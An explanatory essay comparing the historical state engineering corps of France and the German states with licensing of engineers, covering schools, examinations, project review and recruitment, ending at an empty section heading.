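# State Engineering Corps in France and Germany as an Alternative to Licensing Engineers

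## How does a state engineering corps differ from a licence?

A state engineering corps is a permanent body of engineers whom a government recruits, trains, ranks and employs. The best-known example is the French Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the corps for roads and bridges, which dates from 1716. Later French corps included the Corps des Mines, which grew out of the administration of mining. In the German states, Prussia opened the Bauakademie, a building school in Berlin, in 1799 to supply its own building officials. Candidates for senior technical posts had to pass a state examination.

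In the United States, by contrast, Wyoming passed a law in 1907 that required engineers to hold a personal licence, and the other states took roughly forty years to follow (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*, 2011). Fatal construction failures prompted these laws.

People who drive over a bridge cannot check the calculations behind it, and often the official who pays for it can't either, so somebody has to vouch for the engineer. A state corps and a licence are two ways to do this. Governments that need experts on the safety of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. They can train and employ these experts themselves, license them, or rely on whomever private companies hire.

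### Four ways to vouch for an engineer

A state engineering corps and a licence are easy to confuse with each other, and with protected titles and accredited schools, because all four involve some kind of examination and the same engineer may pass through several. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who is examined, at what point in a career, and what a pass confers.

| | Who faces the examination | When | What a pass confers |
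|---|---|---|---|
| Licensure | The individual practitioner | In the American case, around graduation and again after some years of work | The right to do the work and to use the title |
| Title protection | The student, in the school's own examinations | By graduation | The right to use the title, while the work stays open to others |
| School accreditation | The school | At no fixed point in anyone's career | Official standing for the school's degrees |
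| State corps | The candidate for a state school or a state post | Before training in France, after study and practical training in Germany | A place in the school, or eligibility for the post |

Licensure is the strictest of these for people outside government. Only holders of a permit may legally do a certain kind of work. Justia's *2020 Vermont Statutes* (2020) gives a typical definition, in which a licence grants the right to perform the tasks of an occupation and to use its title, and practice without one is unlawful. To get a licence, an American engineer normally earns an accredited degree, passes an examination in engineering fundamentals, works for about four years under a licensed engineer and passes a second examination in professional practice. A state board, usually with a majority of licensed engineers, decides each application and can discipline licence-holders.

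Title protection is weaker than a licence because it reserves a title but leaves the work open to others. Official terms tend to hide this difference, so the useful test is what a person without the credential may still do. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) calls title protection "certification", but it also points out that American "certified nurse aides" need their certificate to work in certain settings, which makes it in effect a licence.

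The European Commission's *Mutual evaluation of regulated professions* (2015), which took civil engineers as its example, places France and Germany among the countries where anyone may do the work but using the title requires a qualification. In Germany the protected title is "engineer". In France it is *ingénieur diplômé* ("graduate engineer"). French public service engineers need not hold the title, and no rule requires it of someone who signs an official document. The company that employs the engineer is generally responsible for the signature. The title can still matter a good deal in practice, because clients and employers may expect it.

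Accreditation is a review of the school, and every US state accepts a degree from an accredited course as the basic educational requirement for a licence. In France, a diploma from an accredited school gives the holder the engineering title directly. According to the European Commission in 2021, the Commission des titres d'ingénieur advises or decides on which institutions may award the diploma, and holders can then work as engineers without any other requirement.

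A corps differs from a licence because its examination leads to a job, which changes the standard candidates have to meet. Everyone who passes a licensing examination gets a licence, but a French *grande école*, a selective higher school outside the universities, admits by competition, so an able candidate can fail because others did better. The penalties also differ. A licensing board can take away an engineer's right to practise anywhere in its state, and other states may then refuse the engineer as well. A corps can hold back a promotion or dismiss a member, but a dismissed engineer can still design things for private clients.

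A corps can dominate its field without a legal monopoly. If the state owns the roads and gives the design work to its own engineers, outsiders may be legally entitled to design a highway bridge but never get the chance.

### Examinations without a general right to practise

France and Germany did not license engineers in general, but both made heavy use of examinations. French candidates competed for entry to the state's schools, and German candidates for senior technical posts sat the state building examination after finishing their studies and practical training. The two countries' examinations seldom conferred a general right to practise. The clearest exception is the compulsory master's examination for the German building trades, which the trade code of 1869 abolished.

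The pattern still held in 2015, when the European Commission counted eight countries that required civil engineers to pass a professional examination: Austria, Croatia, Greece, Italy, Malta, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. France and Germany were not among them. Both set conditions for some tasks, such as checking other people's structural designs, but these are much narrower than a licence to be an engineer.

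There is a reasonable argument for examining only the engineers who enter state service. Nebraska's rules on when to license an occupation, which the National Governors Association reproduces, require that the work pose a sufficient risk of harm to the public, have a scope that the law can define clearly, and consist of tasks that ordinary people do not generally perform for themselves. Practitioners must also work independently, in conditions where nobody can closely supervise them. An engineer in a corps meets the condition about harm but hardly the one about independence, because superiors supervise the work. A private consulting engineer meets both. On this reasoning, a corps reduces the need to license its own members but not the need to license consultants.

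American law contains traces of the same idea. Many states exempt engineers who work for utilities or manufacturers, although Musselman and colleagues counted fourteen states with no such exemption in 2011. Federal engineers don't need a state licence either, but this is weaker evidence because their exemption rests on the federal government's constitutional position. The precedent is a 1920 ruling that a state could not require even a driver's licence from a federal employee. Together, these exemptions leave employers to vouch for engineers in a large part of American engineering.

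### Elites that the state creates and elites that it recognises

French and German engineers had quite different relationships with the state, although the two countries look alike compared with the United States. In *Knowledge-Bearing Elites and Industrial Performance in France and Germany*, the political scientist J. Nicholas Ziegler (1993) described French engineers as part of a "state-created" elite, a term from Ezra Suleiman, and German engineers as "state-recognised". Ziegler wanted to explain why the two countries succeeded at different kinds of industrial policy in the 1980s, but the distinction is useful well beyond that question.

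The École Polytechnique, which opened in 1794, took over the training of French military officers and became the model for the schools that trained civil servants. Its graduates were a state-created elite whose standing came from the school and the public careers that followed. They ranked far above other technical workers. A technician might eventually be promoted to engineer within one firm, but that career was separate from the one a diploma opened.

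In Ziegler's account, German engineers organised before they sought recognition. Heavy industry developed before Germany was unified, so engineers established themselves in private firms. Their association, the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, founded in 1856, fought for influence over technical education and for legal protection of the title "engineer". German engineers also asserted their expertise on practical questions such as the regulation of steam boilers. The state certified their competence but had not formed the profession itself. Ziegler adds that British and American professions also wanted an exclusive licence from the state to provide their services, and guarded their autonomy more closely.

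The distinction between "created" and "recognised" engineers works well for a mechanical engineer in a Ruhr machine factory, but less well for a Prussian building official. The state had trained the official at its own school and examined him before appointment, so he looks much more "created" than "recognised". Germany had both types, and the contrast with France is mostly about which type most influenced the occupation as a whole.

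French engineers could not easily have followed the German path in the early nineteenth century, because the law restricted occupational associations. In the spring of 1791 workers in Paris struck for higher wages. The deputy Isaac-René-Guy Le Chapelier regarded their associations as a return of the guilds, and on 14 June the National Assembly passed the law that bears his name. According to the translation in the Center for History and New Media's *Le Chapelier Law*, Article 1 forbade anyone to re-establish guilds in any form. Under Article 2, people of the same trade or profession who met could not elect a president, keep accounts or draft rules about "their alleged common interests". Article 3 forbade public authorities to receive a petition in the name of an occupation, or to reply to one. Those who made agreements to fix the price of their work faced a fine of 500 livres and lost their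 rights as active citizens for a year.

As a result, no association of engineers could lawfully set its own standards for admission or petition the government to enforce them. In some American states, by contrast, professional societies formally recommend members of the licensing board to the governor. The ban did not apply to the French state's own corps. Didier (2019), in *Engineering and Business Ethics*, notes that the craft guilds disappeared but the administrative corps of state employees still exist. Ziegler concludes that the law left French technical occupations to take their identity mainly from state schools and public careers.

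The 1791 law seems to explain the early period, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées was already 75 years old by then, so the ban only removed possible rivals to it. The ban on trade unions ended in 1884, and other French occupations later acquired governing bodies. Didier dates the order of physicians to 1941 and the order of nurses to 2006. Engineers can still practise without belonging to a comparable body.

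### One bridge under three systems

A designer working on a road bridge with a single 20-metre span, supported at each end, might enter the span as 18 metres by mistake. For an evenly spread load, the greatest bending moment in the beams is M = wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. Because the span is squared, the calculated moment is 81 per cent of the true one, and beams sized to it will have about a fifth less strength than the design needs. Safety margins may well keep the bridge standing, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

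Suppose also that the designer used a wrong rule for wind loads, one that every engineer of the period learned as a student.

Under licensing, the first safeguard is the examinations, which engineers pass years before they design the bridge. These screen out people who do not understand bending moments but do little to prevent slips by people who do. The second safeguard is the licensed engineer who certifies the design. North Carolina's rule on "responsible charge", which the state's transport department summarises in ethics training material (NCDOT (2026)), requires that engineer to have direct control over the work, to examine it as it develops and to have the authority to change or reject it. If a junior colleague typed the 18, the licensed engineer ought to catch it. But if the licensed engineer typed it, the licence itself does not bring in anyone else to check. A sensible road department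 will go over the figures, but it does so as the owner of the road, not because of the licence. The last safeguard is the licensing board's power to discipline engineers. The board can restrict an engineer's area of practice or order further education or re-examination, but it usually acts after a complaint, by which time the bridge may be open to traffic.

In a corps that designs and reviews its own works, an engineer posted to the district prepares the calculations and sends them to a superior, and an important project may then go to a body of senior engineers. Each reviewer can send the design back without losing a fee. They have a fair chance of catching a wrong span in the calculations, provided that they check the calculations against the drawings and don't just read the summary. A mistaken rule for wind loads will probably get through, because the reviewers attended the same schools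 as the designer and learned the same rule, and a junior engineer who doubts it has to say so to the people who decide on promotions. A corps that has already promised the province a bridge may also review the design less strictly than it should.

In the remaining system, a private engineer produces the design and an independent engineer checks it. This system is modelled on Germany's checking engineers, the *Prüfingenieure*. Under the Bavarian regulation, Gesetze-Bayern's *PrüfVBau*, they act on behalf of the building authority and under the supervision of a ministry. They may not check a project they have already worked on, whether as designer, author of the calculations, site manager or contractor. Brandenburg requires candidates to pass an extensive examination before it recognises them, according to the official FIM-Portal, and reserves the title for those it has recognised. The candidates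 are already experienced engineers, and passing gives them the right to check other people's work. Bavaria wrote its rules for buildings, so the road bridge example uses only the checking mechanism.

A checker who recalculates the moment from the drawings will use 20 metres and find the discrepancy at once. A checker who only follows the designer's arithmetic may miss it, because the arithmetic is correct. Independence is less help in catching a mistake in the wind rule. The checker has no stake in the project and no superior in common with the designer, so it is easier to object than it would be in a corps, but someone who works to the same published standard will usually pass the same mistake. The mistake stays in the standard until somebody measures the wind on a real structure.

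## How did France train and employ its state engineers?

France had a corps of road and bridge engineers for three decades before it had a school to train them. Successive governments then added the school, the entrance competition and the central review of projects, often to deal with practical problems such as a shortage of people who could map roads.

### The corps of 1716

The crown employed road engineers before 1716. In *2016 Tricentenaire des Ponts et Chaussées* (2016), an anniversary issue of the French government journal *Pour Mémoire*, the historian Stéphane Blond describes a service of 22 engineers and 11 inspectors general. Each engineer designed and built the works in one tax district, or *généralité*. The inspectors, whom the crown had added in 1713, toured the works looking for bad construction and neglected maintenance. No engineer directed the service as a whole.

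To save money, the regency government dismissed all 33 road engineers at the end of 1715. It could do this because they held commissions that the king could withdraw at any time, whereas other royal officials owned their offices. An order of 1 February 1716 set up a cheaper service with four ranks. The inspector general earned 3,000 livres a year, a "first engineer" and three inspectors earned 2,000 each, and 21 engineers earned 1,800 each, while most engineers had previously earned 2,400. Including travel expenses, the service cost 57,800 livres, about half the previous 117,900. The pay proved too low for the work, and the government soon raised it.

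Blond treats this order as the founding of the corps because it put a technical head, the first engineer, over the engineers in the field. Jacques Gabriel, a royal architect, held the post and coordinated their daily work. The corps did not cover all of France. Provinces that kept control of their own taxes continued to appoint and pay their own engineers.

### Perronet's school

Daniel-Charles Trudaine, a senior finance official, took charge of roads and bridges in 1743. The next year he opened a drawing office to survey the kingdom's roads and plan new ones. According to *Students and engineers*, by the École des ponts et chaussées, the corps had too few engineers for the job, so the office had to train recruits. On 14 February 1747 the king's council gave that task to Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, the engineer of the Alençon district. The École dates its founding to that order, and Perronet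 ran it until he died in 1794.

The state employed the students from the day they began and put them to work on the unfinished maps. There were about fifty students and, until 1796, no official professors. Perronet chose the reference books, which the students read before each session. The most advanced students taught the others geometry, algebra and conic sections, then mechanics, hydraulics and calculus, but leading architects of the time taught architecture. The students competed in examinations three times a year.

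Every year, students at the École des ponts et chaussées also worked alongside serving engineers on building sites in the provinces. The school's own histories disagree about how much of the training this took up. *Teaching and research* puts it at a third, while *Students and engineers* states that most of the teaching took place in the field.

Perronet judged students on their examinations, work rate, earlier studies, outside courses, site assignments and the classes they had taught, according to the École des ponts et chaussées in *The School in History*. Students could take from four to twelve years to finish. The school had about fifty places, so it can have produced only about four to twelve engineers a year.

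The army's engineering school at Mézières, founded in 1748, admitted only nobles, and Ayel's *The French Grandes Écoles* describes a hard mathematics examination that only a quarter of candidates passed. Candidates for the road and bridge school instead had an interview with Perronet. This gave him a great deal of power over who became a state engineer, but he could correct a mistaken first impression over years of site work.

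The school also taught its students how to think about their position. It held essay contests, and in Pour Mémoire the historian Antoine Picon uses the surviving essays to reconstruct what the young engineers believed. In 1783 they had to explain why an engineer needed an enlightened mind and a good heart. In 1785 they compared a great general with a great magistrate and tended to see themselves as the magistrate, who finds the general interest among many private interests.

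Picon thinks this shared outlook helped the corps gain control of most public works by 1789, including ports that military engineers had long run. From 1738 the crown made peasants in much of the country build roads without pay, and Picon points out that engineers who believed they served humanity could conveniently justify this to themselves. But many of the lists of grievances that communities drew up in 1789 demanded an end to both the forced labour and the road administration.

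### Polytechnique and the decree of 1804

Under Perronet's method, the school's best students did most of the teaching. During the Revolution the army took these students, so the school could no longer train the ones who stayed. At the end of 1793 it also had to start training military engineers, because the army's own school was in difficulty.

Jacques-Élie Lamblardie, who succeeded Perronet, proposed a common preparatory school for engineers. It opened in 1794 and was soon renamed the École Polytechnique. Its founders meant it to replace the specialised engineering schools, but the road and bridge school survived as one of its "schools of application". Students learned general science at Polytechnique, then learned how to build at the specialised school.

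Gaspard Riche de Prony, director from 1798 to 1839, ended the system of students teaching each other. An imperial decree of 25 August 1804 then gave the school a fixed constitution, with 60 students and three professors. One professor taught applied mechanics, another architecture and drawing, and the third construction and the geometry of stonecutting. The three professors and four senior engineers of the corps formed a council that met every month to run the school, so the students' future employers had a majority.

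The programme grew steadily after that. The school added administrative law in 1831 and political economy in 1847 because it wanted engineers who could also manage. Eventually it had so many courses that it cut the time for field work, which had been the centre of Perronet's training.

### From the entrance competition to the top grade

A future member of the corps won a place at Polytechnique by competitive examination, and his final rank there decided which branch of state service he could enter. In the 1830s some of those who missed a place in the Corps des Ponts sat in on its school's lectures anyway. Under the current rules, set out in the Ministère de l'action publique's *Décret no 2025-822 du 12 août 2025* (2025), the state still recruits Polytechnique students into its technical corps by their final rank and order of preference. If 30 students want a corps that offers 22 places, the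 eight with the lowest ranks have to go elsewhere.

Ranking students leaves little room for favouritism, which matters when it decides who gets a state career. But it selects them on their knowledge of general science before they have built anything, whereas Perronet could watch his students on site for years. A corps also gets the best students only while they want to join it.

After the specialised school, engineers went to work in the departments, the districts created during the Revolution. In each department, a chief engineer of the corps directed the others. According to Jean-Michel Derex, another of the historians in Pour Mémoire, the minister of public works in 1848 put one engineer in each department in charge of everything to do with rivers, including the rules for water mills and plans for drainage and irrigation. Until then, local engineers had fitted these tasks in around their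 ordinary duties. Jules Chambrelent, a member of the corps, took twenty years to turn the marshes of the Landes, in the south-west, into a forest of pine and oak.

Derex also shows the limits of general training. Throughout the century, landowners and farm experts complained that the engineers knew too little about agriculture. In 1903 the government made a new corps of rural engineers, under the agriculture ministry, responsible for farm water works.

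The Corps des Ponts grew from a few dozen engineers in the eighteenth century to several hundred in the nineteenth, and promotion became more formal. The 2025 decree sets three grades, whose members are titled engineer, chief engineer and general engineer. Within each grade, pay rises in fixed steps, but promotion to the next grade is not automatic. Each year the ministers list the engineers they have chosen to promote, taking account of their appraisals. To become a chief engineer, an engineer needs at least six years of service and a period in a different post. Becoming a general engineer requires sixteen years of service and a further change of post.

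In return for their training, students promise to serve the state for eight years after they join the corps. Those who leave early must repay an amount based on how long they have served, what their studies cost and what the state paid them as students. Someone who started in September 2026 and took the full two years of training would join the corps in 2028 and could become a chief engineer in 2034. They could leave for a private firm in 2036 without repaying anything, or stay and become a general engineer from 2044.

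### How the council reviewed projects

Engineers in the provinces sent their projects to Paris for review. From 1747 Trudaine met every Sunday at his house with the inspectors and the leading engineers who lived in Paris. They discussed designs, inspectors' reports and administrative questions, and Perronet kept the minutes, sometimes with drawings. The revolutionary assembly gave these meetings a legal basis in 1791, and in 1804 they became the Conseil général des Ponts et Chaussées, the general council of the corps.

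The council advised the minister, who made the decisions. Vincent Doom and Stéphane Rodriguez-Spolti of the French national archives describe its duties in Pour Mémoire. The council gave opinions on plans for works and on any technical or accounting question put to it. The government had to consult it on legal disputes that were going to the minister or to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court.

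A case from 1845 shows the procedure. The engineers on the first section of the railway from Paris to Belgium wanted to add works at the Paris terminus, the first Gare du Nord. The council registered their plans as case 2707. A rapporteur named Frissard studied the project and wrote a report. The council then entered its opinion in volume 114 of its deliberations.

As the number of cases grew, the council divided itself into sections for subjects such as roads and navigation. Under rules from 1899, the sections and the full council each met at least once a week, and the minister decided which cases were important enough for the full council.

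This system had most designs reviewed by experienced engineers who had not drawn them. The council and its sections had filled nearly 2,500 registers with their records by 1988. For 1838 to 1888, the archives also hold the draft minutes, which include arguments left out of the final version. Historians have made little use of these records, partly because the records lack detailed indexes, so it is hard to say how often the council stopped a dangerous design. The reviewers belonged to the same corps as the designers, and a committee of the council handled engineers' discipline.

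From 1965 the council spent less time on individual works and more on advising ministers about policy and draft legislation. In 2008 the government replaced it with a council for the environment and sustainable development.

### The Corps des Mines

The Corps des Mines works in almost the same way. Under the 2025 decree, it also takes Polytechnique students by rank, and they must make up more than half but less than 80 per cent of recruits. The others come mainly from the écoles normales supérieures, which train researchers and teachers, and three engineering schools in the Paris region. Members owe the state the same eight years and advance through the same three grades, but they answer to the economy minister.

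Their work now extends beyond mines to industrial safety, public health, measurement standards, banking and insurance. The decree lists inspection, regulation and supervision among their functions. A government that wants experts to oversee a private industry may therefore find this corps a closer model than one known for building the state's own roads.

### Who could not join

The corps depended on subordinates called *conducteurs*, who entered public service by a lesser examination, often as clerks. They could rise slowly, and the École des ponts et chaussées' guide *How to find a Ponts et Chaussées Department engineer* mentions some who ended their careers at a rank equivalent to junior engineer without having attended the school. In the mid-nineteenth century the school created a special examination for them, and from 1890 those with six years of work could also compete with outside candidates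 for places. Léon Eyrolles, a *conducteur*, founded a separate school of public works.

The École des Ponts et Chaussées was also hard for outsiders to enter. For its first century it let in a few "free students", mostly foreigners, who at first could only listen to lectures from the back of the room. In 1851 it began to admit civilian students who had not been to Polytechnique. Many of them struggled with the courses, so the school added preparatory classes in 1875. The civilian students earned a diploma but did not join the corps, and they could not use the title of engineer of the École des Ponts et Chaussées until 1934, the year of a French law on engineering diplomas.

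The school kept women out the longest. In 1920, after a young woman asked about careers, its governing council found no obstacle to admitting women. Several sat the entrance examination over the next ten years, but none qualified. In the 1930s the council reconsidered the question after a request to admit foreign women. Its members argued that "it takes men to manage construction sites" and decided to read the rules as excluding women, although they acknowledged that no rule did so explicitly.

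In 1959, Marie-France Clugnet became the first woman to enter the school, as a civilian student. Women could not join the corps until later, because it recruited its students from Polytechnique, which admitted only men until 1972. Nicole Gontier, the first woman among the corps students, graduated in 1977. By 2016 a woman, Anne Marie Levraut, headed the corps.

### The corps today

In 2009 the government merged the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées with the corps of rural, water and forest engineers, the successors of the rural engineers of 1903. The new corps is called the Corps des ingénieurs des ponts, des eaux et des forêts (bridge, water and forest engineers). In 2013 the former bridge engineers were the smaller of the two merged groups. *Bilan gestion IPEF 2013* (2017), an official staff report, counted 1,606 of them that year, compared with 1,762 from the other corps. Another 246 engineers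 had joined since the merger.

The merged corps reports to the ministries for sustainable development and agriculture, according to the École des ponts et chaussées in *Training for engineers from the Corps des Ponts*. Its members now spend much of their time on public policy. The 2025 decree gives them the task of designing, carrying out and evaluating policies on subjects from climate and housing to food and the prevention of natural disasters. It also puts this corps, the Corps des Mines, and the state's corps of armaments engineers and corps of statisticians under common rules for grades and promotion.

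Recruitment is broader than it used to be, and Polytechnique can supply at most 60 per cent of the student engineers. Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 7 juillet 2026 portant nomination* (2026) lists the 45 who started in September 2026. Of these, 22 came from Polytechnique, 11 from AgroParisTech (the national school for agriculture and the environment), three from the École normale supérieure and nine from other scientific schools. They train for up to two years in a programme run jointly by the École des Ponts and AgroParisTech. New specifications for the programme, dated 17 June, appear in Journal officiel (2026).

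Lower-ranking staff now have a proper route in as well. Between 28 and 40 per cent of each year's places must go to serving public employees, either through an internal competition or by promotion after at least twelve years of service. Those eligible for promotion include the state public works engineers, the modern equivalent of the *conducteurs*. A further competition is open to people with doctorates.

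*Bilan IPEF 2018* (2020) shows that the corps shrank from 3,614 members in 2013 to 3,318 at the end of 2018, a drop of 8 per cent, partly because of retirements. An official review from 2020–21, the Ministère de l'agriculture's *Évaluation de la politique de recrutement et de gestion des ingénieurs*, used the 2018 figure because it had no newer one. If the student route typically brings in 45 engineers a year and a career lasts about forty years, that route can sustain only about 1,800 engineers. Mid-career recruits add to that, but probably not enough to keep the corps at its 2018 size, so it may well be smaller today.

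The reviewers were more concerned about expertise than about numbers. About a fifth of the corps's members had doctorates, and the reviewers wanted more than 30 per cent by 2045, so that the corps could deal with scientists abroad as equals and give ministers specialised advice. But young engineers had been losing interest in doctorates for a decade, and the corps could not fill all the doctoral places it offered. Engineers who did take a doctorate got a carefully chosen first post, but after that the ministries managed their careers like everyone else's and kept no central record of their expertise.

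## How did the German states train and examine their engineers?

Prussia, the largest German state, set up a building authority before it had a school to staff it, as France had done. In 1770 it created the Oberbaudepartement, a building department in Berlin that oversaw the local building offices in the provinces. According to Nägelke and Welzbacher's *Staatsaffäre Architektur* (2024), the department issued guidelines to those offices, inspected their work and designed the most important projects itself. For almost thirty years it tried to train the staff it needed with part-time lectures.

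### A school inside the building department

A decree of 1773 required a *Bauconducteur*, a junior building official, to know subjects including surveying, mechanics, hydraulics and the construction of buildings and waterworks. According to Eduard Dobbert's *Chronik der Königlichen Technischen Hochschule zu Berlin*, an official history of 1899, the decree ordered two members of the department to give lectures and invited local scholars to join them if they had time. Later, four members lectured each winter, but their other duties often forced them to cancel.

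In 1798 the minister in charge of the department, Friedrich Leopold von Schroetter, complained to the king that good building officials were scarce everywhere. The Academy of Arts in Berlin already taught architecture, but mostly for grand buildings, and the provinces needed people who could build barns, dykes and roads. The king approved a new school, the Bauakademie, on 18 March 1799. He gave it an initial 3,400 thalers and, for its upkeep, one per cent of the value of all building estimates sent to the department for review. The school's income therefore depended on how much the state was building, although the king reserved the right to trim its planned budget of 8,000 thalers a year.

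Three of the four directors were senior members of the department. The 23 subjects included arithmetic, river engineering and writing official letters. Each January the provincial authorities had to report their upcoming works, so that advanced students could go there as overseers or take delivery of materials. At first, applicants only had to be 15, write legibly, do everyday sums and know a little Latin and French.

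The king was soon dissatisfied, and in February 1801 he told his ministers to admit better-prepared students and never to forget that the school should produce "practical building officials and no professors". The directors agreed about admissions but defended the scientific lectures. They argued that a builder without theory can only copy what he has already seen, so he makes mistakes as soon as he meets a new case.

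That May the school became a division of the building department. The department's councillors had to visit every course at least once a week and report on the students' diligence and behaviour. Each councillor was also supposed to keep track of the students from the province he supervised, so that he would know whom to propose when a post there became vacant.

It is hard to examine people impartially in such a small circle, and the king seems to have seen this. He wanted students to face examiners who neither ran the school nor taught there, "where possible", but often it can't have been. In the 1830s and 1840s, for example, Gotthilf Hagen taught hydraulic engineering at the school while he sat on the Oberbaudeputation, the department's successor, which examined the candidates.

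The school did not always belong to the building authority. From 1809 it shared its management with the Academy of Arts, whose director was a painter of historical scenes. In 1824 the government moved the school to the ministry of trade and ordered it to concentrate on technical subjects. The number of students rose from 56 to 113 within a year.

### One candidate's route in the 1830s

Peter Beuth, a senior trade official, took over the school in 1831 and renamed it the Allgemeine Bauschule, or general building school. Until then the state had expected every candidate to master everything from farm buildings to palaces and harbours. According to an official report of that year, this made candidates superficial in everything and ignorant of ordinary work. New rules created separate grades of official, each with its own examinations.

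Under the 1831 rules for the Allgemeine Bauschule, a young man who wanted a state building post first had to qualify as a surveyor. He had to finish the second-highest class of a *Gymnasium*, an academic secondary school, then work for a year with a surveyor and pass the surveyors' examination before he could apply to the school. The entrance examination in April was open to the public and tested his surveying again, according to Christiane Salge's annotated translation of the rules, *Regulations for the Allgemeine Bauschule*.

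The basic course took two years, with 30 to 41 hours of classes a week. The student took physics, trigonometry, statics, building construction, machinery, road building, cost estimates, botany and landscape drawing. Attendance was compulsory, and he received a certificate only if his marks in every subject were "good" or "excellent".

The course cost 130 thalers in fees, and a third year for the higher grade brought the total to 190. Salge estimates that a family of four could have lived at a bare subsistence level on these amounts for twelve to eighteen months. About four-fifths of Berliners could not have afforded the course.

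After the course the candidate took a mainly theoretical examination before the Oberbaudeputation. From 1836 the school and the Oberbaudeputation shared a new building, with classrooms on the second floor and the authority on the third. Karl Friedrich Schinkel, who headed the authority, designed the building and, according to German History in Documents and Images, lived there.

The candidate then spent two years on building sites under a state official before taking a second, more practical examination. If he passed, he became a *Land- und Wegebaumeister*, a master builder for rural buildings and roads, and the state could give him a post.

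To work on major town buildings or waterworks, an engineer had to become a building inspector, which took another year of study and two more examinations. Only inspectors who had qualified in both branches could hold the most senior technical posts in the provinces. These posts therefore required at least five examinations, including the one in surveying.

Salge estimates that the whole route took five to six years or more. Theodor Weishaupt, one of the few students whose career she could trace, took about seven. He entered the school in 1836, at about 19, left in 1839 and passed the inspector's examination in 1843. He went into railway construction and later became a director in the ministry.

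Candidates could sit the state's examinations without attending the Berlin school. Graduates of other institutions, such as the academy in Munich, could register, although the ministry promised to favour the Berlin school's best students when it hired. The Prussian examinations came later in a candidate's career than the French entrance competition, so the examiners could judge people who had already spent years on building sites, but a candidate who failed had lost those years and his fees.

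The number of students fell from 99 in the winter of 1831 to 32 a year later and 26 in 1835. The lower number may have been close to what the state needed. Prussia had 327 local building officials in the middle of the century. If each served for thirty years, the state had to replace about eleven a year, and a two-year course with 26 students could produce about thirteen. Some of these students were training as private builders, however, so the course produced few more officials than the state needed, if any.

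### What the building officials did

Provincial building officials designed small works themselves, such as schools and housing for lower officials. If a project exceeded a cost limit, which was 50,000 marks in 1911, they had to send their plans and estimates to Berlin, where the central authority approved, altered or replaced them. For large projects such as courts and railway stations, Berlin drew up the preliminary design, and the provincial offices usually helped to develop it and supervised construction. Nägelke and Welzbacher date this system to the 1830s and 1840s at the latest, and its main features lasted until the 1930s.

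The Prussian authority's review of projects resembled that of the French council of the Ponts et Chaussées, except that the Prussian authority often redrew the designs as well as commenting on them. A drawing from 1826–27 for a department store on Unter den Linden, Berlin's main avenue, shows how thoroughly reviewing and designing could mix. Art historians long took it for Schinkel's own design because it bears his signature. The archivist Reinhart Strecke showed from the files that Schinkel had signed it as the official who checked the project. His assistant Heinrich Bürde probably drew it.

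Central review created a lot of paperwork. A reform in 1852 cut the number of local building officials from 327 to 279 and put new senior inspectors over them. Three years later the minister had to issue a decree on "reducing the amount of writing", because local officials were preparing detailed estimates for buildings that had no settled plan or funding. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether all this checking made buildings safer. Nägelke and Welzbacher focus mostly on cost, style and organisation, and they find even the basic procedure before 1840 difficult to reconstruct.

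### From five examinations to one

In 1848, students at Beuth's school complained that its rules seemed designed only to get future architects used to bureaucratic compulsion. Friedrich August Stüler, an architect who had taught there and now sat on the Oberbaudeputation, had argued in 1846 that the school neglected artistic ability and should separate architecture from engineering more clearly.

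In 1849 the ministry restored the name Bauakademie, ended compulsory attendance and no longer required candidates to qualify as surveyors first. It reduced the state examinations to two, one for the *Bauführer*, or site manager, and one for the *Baumeister*, or master builder. A candidate could now take the second in either buildings or roads and waterworks. (Private builders had an examination of their own.)

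Architects and engineers still shared much of their training. In 1867 Prussia's central building authority voted by a large majority against separating the two professions. K. E. O. Fritsch, editor of the Berlin architects' association's weekly paper, protested that in an age of railways and telegraphs this left Prussia alone among the great nations of Europe.

By the early twentieth century, engineers had their own branches. The rules of 1 April 1906, printed in the district government's official gazette, *Amtsblatt der Königlichen Regierung zu Düsseldorf* (1906), divided candidates among buildings, water and roads, railways, and machinery. They also moved most of the academic testing to the colleges so that the state could concentrate on practical training and a single final examination.

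| | 1831 | 1849 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before study | Second-highest class of a Gymnasium, a year of surveying | Full Gymnasium or equivalent, a year with a master builder | School-leaving certificate |
| Study | Two years, and a third for inspectors | Two years, then at least one more | Engineering diploma from a technical college |
| Practical training for the state examinations | Two years between the master builder's examinations | At least two years between the examinations | Three years, or two and a quarter for machinery |
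| State examinations | Three for a master builder, five for a senior post | Two | One |

### The Regierungsbaumeister

In 1906, a graduate who wanted a senior technical post had to apply to the minister of public works within six months of getting his diploma. The ministry accepted only as many future officials as it expected to need. The applicant had to send his certificates, proof of good conduct and a medical report. Railway engineers had to be able to tell colours apart, presumably because they would work with signals.

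A candidate also needed officially certified proof that he had the means to live "in keeping with his station" for four years. Training took three years, and the examination could take most of a fourth. The state might pay him while he worked on construction, if it had the funds, but it paid nothing for the rest of his training. The French state, by contrast, had employed Perronet's students from their first day. Prussia therefore shut out able graduates whose families could not support them, even though it examined everyone by the same standard.

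Once sworn in, the graduate became a *Regierungsbauführer*, a government site manager in training. If he had chosen water and roads, he spent the first year preparing and running works. He then helped to manage construction for at least eighteen months, if possible through every stage of a project. He finished with three months in a local building office and three at a provincial authority, where he learned about contracts and accounts and how to check other people's designs. His supervisor inspected his work diary every month. Mechanical engineers had a different programme, which included at least three months on locomotives and the engine drivers' examination.

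The state examination had three parts. The candidate first prepared a complete design at home and declared in writing that nobody had helped him. He had four months for the design, or six if he specialised in buildings. He then solved problems under supervision for three days and faced two days of oral questions. These covered his technical field, administrative law, estimates, contracts and building regulations. He could repeat a failed part once, and a second failure barred him from a state career.

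A successful candidate for the state service received the title of *Regierungsbaumeister*, or government master builder. He had to go wherever the minister sent him, had no right to continuous paid work and could lose his post if he proved unsuitable. After five years the minister could make the appointment permanent. He then had a right to a pension, and the state could dismiss him only through disciplinary proceedings. If he resigned, he kept the title with "a. D." (out of service) after it. The rules did not require him to repay anything, probably because he had largely supported himself.

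Where there was room, the ministry also trained graduates without promising them a post. They took the same examination, and those who passed could call themselves "state-examined master builders" but gained no exclusive right to practise. Otherwise, the procedure was much like the American route to a licence. These engineers fit Ziegler's description of a "state-recognised" elite.

### Why there was no single German corps

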